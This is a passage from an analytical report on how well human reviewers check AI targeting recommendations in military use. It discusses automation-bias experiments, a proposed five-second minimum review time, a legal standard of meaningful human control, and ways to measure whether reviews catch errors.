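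People also seem to learn only about the kind of failure they have seen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained some students with a program that twice failed to raise an alarm. Of these students, 18 percent overlooked the first fault that the program missed after training, compared with 80 percent of those who had only been warned. But when the program gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. A destroyer's crew would therefore need to practise with both attackers that the software fails to flag and harmless boats that it labels as attackers.

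This training takes exercise time, and it can make crews so suspicious that they override good advice. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after the early failure and had not fully recovered after 15 correct diagnoses, although the students did not take significantly longer over their checks. Instructors should therefore include plenty of correct recommendations and count how many the crew rejects.

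### Asking for a judgement first

An interface can also withhold the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The luggage and alien-medicine experiments suggest that this order protects hurried people better, though it takes longer. On the destroyer, the software would still have to point out the boat, because the officer can't study hundreds of tracks. But it could hide its classification and the 94 percent figure until she had entered what she thought the boat was and what it was doing.

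Asking reviewers for their own judgment first may work better for fixed targets, where time is less scarce. A reviewer could look at a recent image and answer the question "What is this building?" before seeing the database label. In Minab, the playground and sports markings might have led someone to answer "a school". If the answer and the label differ, a second reviewer should take the case, because the first may be reluctant to change a recorded answer.

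Telling people to be careful is less effective. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received a message whenever their trust in the aid was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not improve their accuracy.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, gives a reason to delay the recommendation rather than remove it. Participants seemed to study the information more closely without a recommendation, but they decided faster and more accurately with one.

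### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In an article for ARI, Viteznik proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a recommendation and an attack whenever the target is a person or a platform such as a ship or vehicle. Systems such as Trophy, which defeats incoming rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds, would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule for operational reasons.

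She bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. She says drivers with less than about three seconds can't build even minimal awareness of their surroundings, and that extra time keeps helping noticeably until about seven seconds. Her figures closely resemble those in Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*.

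Lu and his colleagues showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated videos of motorway traffic. After each video, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. In an earlier pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the shortest time was three seconds.

The table combines the results of the main experiment with those of earlier studies that Lu and colleagues summarise.

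| What the person had to do | Time |
|---|---|
| Look up from another task | 0.5 seconds on average |
| Put their hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds on average |
| Check the mirrors | About 3 seconds on average |
| Judge how many cars were nearby | Most improvement came within 7 seconds |
| Detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as when already driving | At least 8 seconds |
| Judge where the cars were | Most improvement came within 12 seconds |
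| Judge the cars' relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds |

Five seconds looks short even for drivers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the time drivers need depends on how complex the traffic is, so no single figure fits every situation. They add that their results may underestimate this time, since the participants were alert and knew what they would have to report. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds. EE World reports a study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

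The bigger problem is that validating a target is a different task from noticing a road hazard. A driver can see most of the evidence through the windscreen, but the officer has to gather hers, and her quickest check takes 40 seconds. In five seconds she can only read the recommendation. The 20-second reviews reported in Gaza are four times as long as the rule requires.

Viteznik replies that five seconds is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that commanders and rules of engagement could require more. She admits that five extra seconds might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. She says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, although The Times reported 60.

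A minimum review time would still do some good, since it would prevent commanders from approving an attack the instant a recommendation appears. But the rule is meant for decisions that are not time-critical, when reviewers can most easily take minutes or hours. An organisation under pressure to produce targets could also treat meeting the minimum as proof that a review took place.

The main objection to a delay is that it gives an advantage to an enemy that doesn't have one. Viteznik acknowledges that China or Russia could field systems that attack at machine speed, but points out that American forces already work with delays in their data and communications. Her answer is convincing for deliberate strikes. At the pace reported in Iran, about 340 targets a day, a five-second delay per target would add about 28 minutes of waiting a day, and much less if reviewers worked in parallel. The objection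 is stronger for a drone swarm. An attack drone is arguably both a platform and an incoming munition, so the law would have to specify whether the exemption covers it.

Viteznik takes her upper limit from research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to identify friends and enemies. That is weak evidence against longer reviews, because the delays left people working with old positions, which is not a problem for an officer whose screen keeps updating while she checks. A better minimum would be the measured validation time for that kind of target, with exemptions for attacks that leave less time.

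### A standard based on what people can assess

Amoroso and colleagues set a standard for human review based on what decision-makers are able to do, rather than a minimum number of seconds. Decision-makers must be "in a position to assess the veracity" of what the machine infers from its sensors, make an informed judgement about its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter its advice. A reviewer who can only confirm that the marked person is male does not meet this standard, however long the review lasts.

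They adapted the standard from a 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross on autonomous weapons. To meet it, they want screens that slow people down before high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility and training that encourages scepticism. The standard identifies the right ability but gives no way to tell whether a particular reviewer has it. Timing reviewers' validations and planting errors for them to catch could show whether they do.

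The standard draws on the legal duty to take precautions in attack. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

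How thorough a check can be depends partly on the time available. A crew with 30 seconds before a missile hits can't do a one-hour check. An army that created the time shortage itself, by rewarding output or sending reviewers too many files, has a much weaker excuse for inadequate checks.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reviews reported in Gaza breached the duty, but they rely on anonymous accounts that the Israeli military disputes. They also argue that using a system with a known error rate of about 10 percent means accepting that some attacks will hit people who are not lawful targets. The error rate alone doesn't settle the legal question, because any large campaign will include some mistakes. Their case is stronger if a longer review was feasible and would have caught many of the errors.

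### Proposals in Congress and international forums

Like Directive 3000.09, the Senate's draft defence bill would not specify the length or quality of a review. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) proposes questions that members should ask Defense Department officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Congress would learn most by asking for numbers, such as how long reviewers spend on each target and how many they reject.

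Amoroso and colleagues want governments to discuss human control of decision-support systems in the review process of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and at the Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. They also call for an inquiry into where armed forces already use such systems in ways that make human control difficult, and suggest a binding treaty. They acknowledge obstacles, including poor relations between the United States and China and the withdrawal of some countries from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. If a treaty proves impossible, they want countries to put the standard into their military manuals. This is less ambitious but could happen sooner, because a country can change its manual without other countries' agreement.

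### How to tell whether a review is a real check

Three measurements show whether a review can catch errors, and a commander can make all of them without knowing how the software works.

Time per item is the easiest measure to collect, because the system can record when a reviewer opens and closes each file. Averages can mislead, since nine approvals of 20 seconds and one review of 57 minutes average six minutes. The commander should instead look at how many reviews were shorter than the measured validation time.

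The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. If the software is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers reject 2 percent of its recommendations, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. Reviewers with a higher override rate may still miss many errors. If they catch only half of the errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of the correct recommendations, they will override 9.5 percent in total, which is close to the software's error rate.

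The most direct way to test whether a crew catches errors is to plant known mistakes among correct recommendations, in an exercise or in a copy of the system that can't trigger an attack. Organisers should plant different kinds of error, avoid announcing the test and use enough cases to estimate the crew's catch rate well. If a crew catches 10 of 20 planted errors, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. If it catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent.

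| Question | Compare with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How long does each review take? | The measured validation time for that kind of case | Many reviews are shorter |
| How often do reviewers override the software? | The software's error rate in independent tests | The override rate is far below the error rate |
| How many planted errors do they catch? | The share they catch when they have enough time | They catch far fewer at the normal working pace |
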